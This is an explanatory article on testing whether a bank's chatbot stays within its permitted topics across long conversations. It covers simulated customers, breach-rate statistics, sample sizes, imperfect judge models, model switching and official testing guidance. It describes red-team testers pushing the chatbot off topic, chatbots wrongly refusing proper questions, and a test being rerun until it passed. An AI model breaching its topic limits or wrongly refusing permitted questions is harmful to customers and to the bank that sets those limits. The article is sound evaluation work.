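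In a bank's test, a customer that echoes the chatbot might stop asking for pension advice and start offering help with cards. The chatbot would then have no off-topic requests to refuse, so its restriction would look stronger than it is.

Luo and Laban changed only how the conversation history was presented to each model. They stored every message under its real speaker, then relabelled it as "self" or "partner" for whichever model was about to write. The human checkers then found no echoing, and persona drift fell on most measures but didn't disappear. A bank should therefore check whether its simulated customers are still pursuing their goals late in each conversation, and discard the conversations in which they aren't.

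*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator less freedom. One model reads the chatbot's reply and works out what has happened, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and a model puts that move into words. For the bank, the rules could make an escalating customer go one step further after an answer and try a smaller step after a refusal. Swapping the model behind the simulator changed pass rates by no more than 4%.

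TurnFlow tests how well models keep track of a user's own requirements, so its scores aren't breach rates, but its "scope creep" scenarios resemble gradual escalation. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet grows through small requests into a large software project, and the user then asks for a timetable for finishing it in a couple of months. The correct reply is that this is unrealistic. The nine models tested passed 25% of the scope creep scenarios on average, and the best passed 44%.

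Chen and colleagues also found a problem with replaying old conversations. They took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave each model the user messages from the other's conversation. The model that had failed now passed 46% of the time, and the model that had passed now failed 54% of the time. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the result in only 3.6% of cases. A bank comparing two models should therefore let the simulated customer respond to each one rather than reuse a transcript.

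#### Simulated and real people

Even a simulator that stays in role may be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, behaved more alike, and pushed back less when something went wrong. The lack of pushback matters when testing a topic restriction, because customers who push back are the most likely to break it.

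Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that a chatbot's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users also exposed different failures than real people did, and were least representative of speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *MirrorBench* (2026) adds that simulated users can be wordy and have inconsistent goals.

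Simulated customers are still good for comparing turn 1 with turn 50, or one prompt with another, since the simulation's faults affect both sides of the comparison. They are less reliable for predicting how many real customers will get an off-topic answer. To estimate that, the bank should also have a smaller group of people use the chatbot, with some of them told to get it off topic any way they like.

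### From turns to conversations

Let hₜ be the chance of a breach at turn t if there has been none before. The chance of at least one breach in a conversation of n turns is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

If every turn carries the same independent chance h, this simplifies to

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

A chatbot that goes off topic in 0.1% of its replies (h) would do so at least once in 4.9% of 50-turn conversations, or about one in twenty.

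The same formula applies to wrongful refusals. If a chatbot accepts 99% of proper questions, a customer who asks 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Assuming a constant breach rate underestimates the risk of a long conversation if the rate rises from turn to turn. Suppose the chance of a breach is 0.1% at turn 1 and rises by 0.02 percentage points at each later turn, reaching 1.08% at turn 50. The chance of at least one breach in those 50 turns is then about 26%. A bank that measured the rate only at turn 1 and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 4.9%.

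Calculating from an average also fails when breaches cluster. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations of 50 turns each, one has a breach at every turn and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1% per turn, but only 0.1% of conversations contain a breach. The bank should therefore count the conversations with at least one breach and report the number of breaches in each, instead of calculating either from an average.

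The test will probably include far more pushing customers than the bank will get in real life, so it needs to weight the results. Suppose that 94% of customers stay on topic and 0.1% of their conversations contain a breach, 5% wander and have a rate of 2%, and 1% push and have a rate of 40%. The overall rate is

0.94 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.59%.

Two thirds of the conversations with breaches come from the 1% of customers who push the chatbot to go off topic. If the off-topic answers they get are mostly recipes and poems, the bank may care more about the customers who drift off topic and get pension advice.

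### How many conversations are enough

If the true rate of conversations with a breach is r, the chance of seeing none in N independent conversations is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, about 3/N. If 300 conversations produce no breaches, the rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 conversations without a breach.

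A strict demand for zero breaches will often fail a chatbot that is good enough. If the true rate is 0.5% and the bank's limit is 1%, the chatbot still has a 78% chance of at least one breach in 300 conversations. The bank can allow for a few breaches by running more conversations:

| Breaches found | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1% | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
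| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These numbers apply separately to each kind of customer, and only to independent conversations. Fifty turns of one conversation aren't 50 separate tests, and running ten scripts 30 times each gives little evidence of how the chatbot would handle an eleventh.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are enough to find common failures, but 50 correct refusals in a row are still compatible with a breach rate of almost 6%. In a footnote, IMDA estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. The usual formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that failure rate is only 63%.

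#### Setting the pass mark

The bank should choose its pass mark and the number of conversations before it sees any results. IMDA gives the same advice about the pass mark, to prevent "moving goalposts". It also separates failures that a company can tolerate at a low rate from those that should block the release even if they happen once. A bank might accept a chatbot that gives recipes in 2% of the conversations where users push it off topic, but investigate every case of investment advice.

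According to IMDA, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% of a chatbot's responses to be safe by default. Its prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, so 95% may be reasonable there. But if a chatbot had a 95% chance of refusing each off-topic question, independently of the others, someone who asked ten would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

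Maiorano's results show why the number of test runs matters too. The product needed a pass rate of at least 70%. The team ran the simulated-user test nine times on 12 May 2026, with pass rates between 57% and 70%, and the last run passed. Some of the improvement may be real, since the team was fixing faults during this period. But if the true pass rate had been 63% all day, there would have been nearly an even chance that at least one of the nine runs would reach 70%.

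### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read 3,000 long conversations closely, so another language model usually decides which ones contain a breach. Its mistakes matter most when breaches are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out the relation, which in terms of breaches is

observed rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f,

where r is the true rate, s is the share of real breaches that the judge catches and f is the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags.

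Suppose 3 of 3,000 conversations contain a breach, and the judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. It will flag about 33 conversations, of which about 30 are false alarms. The observed breach rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones.

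Luo and Laban's judge sometimes overcounted echoing and sometimes undercounted it. After they fixed the echoing problem, the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations in which people found no echoing. With the older method, which did produce echoing, the judge found less of it than the human checkers did in eight of the nine pairings.

In principle, the bank can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

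r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this kind of correction, using a small set of conversations labelled by people and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. With the judge above, a 1% limit on the true rate becomes a 1.9% limit on the flagged rate.

Such corrections work poorly for very rare breaches. If the judge's false-alarm rate were really 0.8% and the bank assumed 1%, the corrected breach rate in the example would be negative. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human-checked conversations, so it is much easier for people to read the 33 flagged ones.

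Reading the flagged conversations removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the breaches the judge missed. The bank can estimate the share of breaches the judge misses by adding 100 conversations with known breaches and counting how many it catches. If it catches only 70%, the bank needs about 4,300 conversations with no detected breach, instead of 3,000, to show a breach rate below 0.1%.

The judge should also check as few replies as the test allows. If it wrongly flags 1% of replies and checks all 50 in a conversation, about 40% of conversations that stay on topic will get at least one false flag. When the testers ask an off-topic question in a copy of the conversation, the judge has to check only the reply to that question.

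### Changing the model

The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the classifier's threshold. It should keep some of the questions fixed so that results remain comparable. Maiorano added failed cases to the single-question test, which is a good way to stop old faults from returning. But that test grew from 13 to 138 questions, and its success rate fell slightly, probably because the questions had become harder. The bank should also hide some questions from the people who write the prompt, who may otherwise fit it to the test.

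The model can also change during a conversation, for example when the usual one is overloaded and the software switches to a backup. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this at the British bank NatWest in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. The researchers compared that final reply with the one the second model gave when it had written all the earlier replies itself. They tried all pairings of nine models.

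On a three-turn test in which format rules accumulate, switching models partway through changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse when GPT-5-nano had written them. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change, compared with about four expected by chance.

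The result fits the evidence that models imitate earlier replies in their context, though the study didn't test topic rules. A strict backup model might become looser if it takes over after the first model has given pension advice, and a looser one might do better after a series of clear refusals.

Khraishi and colleagues recommend testing the backup model before it goes live by having it continue real past conversations. Replays suit this test because the backup model would take over conversations that another model had written. They were misleading in TurnFlow because the aim there was to compare models fairly. A bank without past conversations can use the ones from its own tests.

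### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance covers parts of this plan, but doesn't set a minimum conversation length. IMDA's kit is the most specific about topic limits, and advises companies to check that a chatbot with a limited subject declines questions outside it. It also warns that fixed question sets are less suited to extended conversations, and recommends red teaming for these, with testers actively searching for failures. One suggested measure is the number of turns before an unsafe reply. But a bank could follow the kit's advice on question sets, red teaming and out-of-domain topics and still stop each test conversation at turn 5.

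The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted two documents on testing AI. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. NIST says the method can be adapted to many kinds of AI, but its announcement doesn't mention conversation length. A separate NIST pilot, ARIA, combines expert labels with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

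NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, leaves out red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses.

Lei and colleagues write that NIST, the EU AI Act and OWASP (a foundation that publishes software security advice) all identify operating out of scope as a critical vulnerability. A bank can cite this to justify the cost of testing its topic list, but it doesn't establish how many turns to test.

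### After release

Real customers will ask things that no tester thought of, so the bank should keep checking a sample of conversations after launch. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each reply and looking especially closely at the first replies after a switch between models. The bank should also compare the lengths of real conversations with those it tested. If the test stopped at turn 50 and some customers reach turn 90, the bank can extend the test or limit session length.

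A session limit makes testing easier, because no customer can have a longer conversation than the bank has tested. The limit should count tokens as well as turns. It won't stop determined users, and other customers may have to explain their problem twice. The software could reduce this repetition by carrying harmless details, such as the type of account, into the new conversation. The limit should never cut off somebody who is reporting a fraud or is in distress.
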